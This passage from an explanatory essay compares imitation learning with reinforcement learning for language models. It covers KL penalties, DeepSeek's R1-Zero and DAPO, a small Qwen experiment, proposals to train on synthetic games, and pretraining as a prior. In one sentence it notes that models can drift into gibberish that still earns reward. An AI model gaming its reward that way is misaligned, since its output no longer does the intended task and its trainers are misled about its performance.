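|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a strong penalty (0.5) | 92% |
| Imitation, then rewards with a weaker penalty (0.1) | 66% |

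The results show that tying an agent to human play holds it back, but much of the effect seems to come from the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could end up with the same policy. They argue that language models need it because they otherwise drift into gibberish that still earns reward. R1-Zero's training weakens that argument. DeepSeek gave its penalty a weight of only 0.001 and regularly updated the reference model used to measure drift, and *DAPO* has no such penalty. Both used rules to check answers, which are harder to exploit than a neural network.

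A second experiment trained a small Qwen model to recognise perpendicular vectors. With reinforcement learning alone, the model scored 93% on new questions. When it learned from example answers first, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on new ones. This supports DeepSeek's decision to skip example answers, but both versions started from a model pretrained on text, so the experiment doesn't test whether that pretraining does harm.

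Han and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning from scratch is infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. They propose starting with artificial games that use only a few symbols, so that random attempts sometimes succeed, and making the games gradually harder. The network would keep its middle layers when it moved on to language, and it would look up facts in a separate memory instead of storing them in its weights. They find it encouraging that training on code often helps models with other kinds of reasoning, but they acknowledge that training on narrow games might not transfer. Nobody has yet found games for which it does. GREMLIN's random games, for example, produced a learning rule that still lost to DQN.

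### Pretraining as the missing prior

AlphaZero's success without human games is the main precedent for this proposal, and for companies like Ineffable Intelligence that reject pretraining. But in self-play the opponent is always evenly matched, so the agent's success rate is about 50% from the first game. An agent trying to prove a theorem or repair a program has no such guarantee, and at first nearly all its rewards will be 0.

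Pretraining gives the agent a reasonable success rate on such tasks. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on the AIME before reinforcement learning. If it had a 15.6% chance of success on every question, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. The model wrote grammatical sentences, used equations and tried relevant methods, so its answers were plausible solutions instead of random strings, and the reward only had to indicate which ones worked.

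In AIXI's terms, pretraining supplies a different *prior*, or set of initial probabilities. AIXI's own prior favours short programs, and it can be defined in one line but is impossible to compute. A pretrained model instead gives higher probability to what people have found worth writing down. This prior is much narrower, but it is fast to use and already excludes most ideas that never work. It can also lead an agent to choose badly, as misleading action names did in the bandit tests.

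The text that supplies the prior is far longer than the learning rule. GRPO can be described in a paragraph, while 14.8 trillion tokens come to about 70 trillion characters, assuming the same number of characters per token as *nanochat*'s training text. Some of that text provides specific knowledge, such as the names of rivers, which an agent could look up when needed. The text also provides general skill in breaking down problems and checking results. Nobody knows how small a body of text, or how short a program for generating experience, could provide that skill alone.
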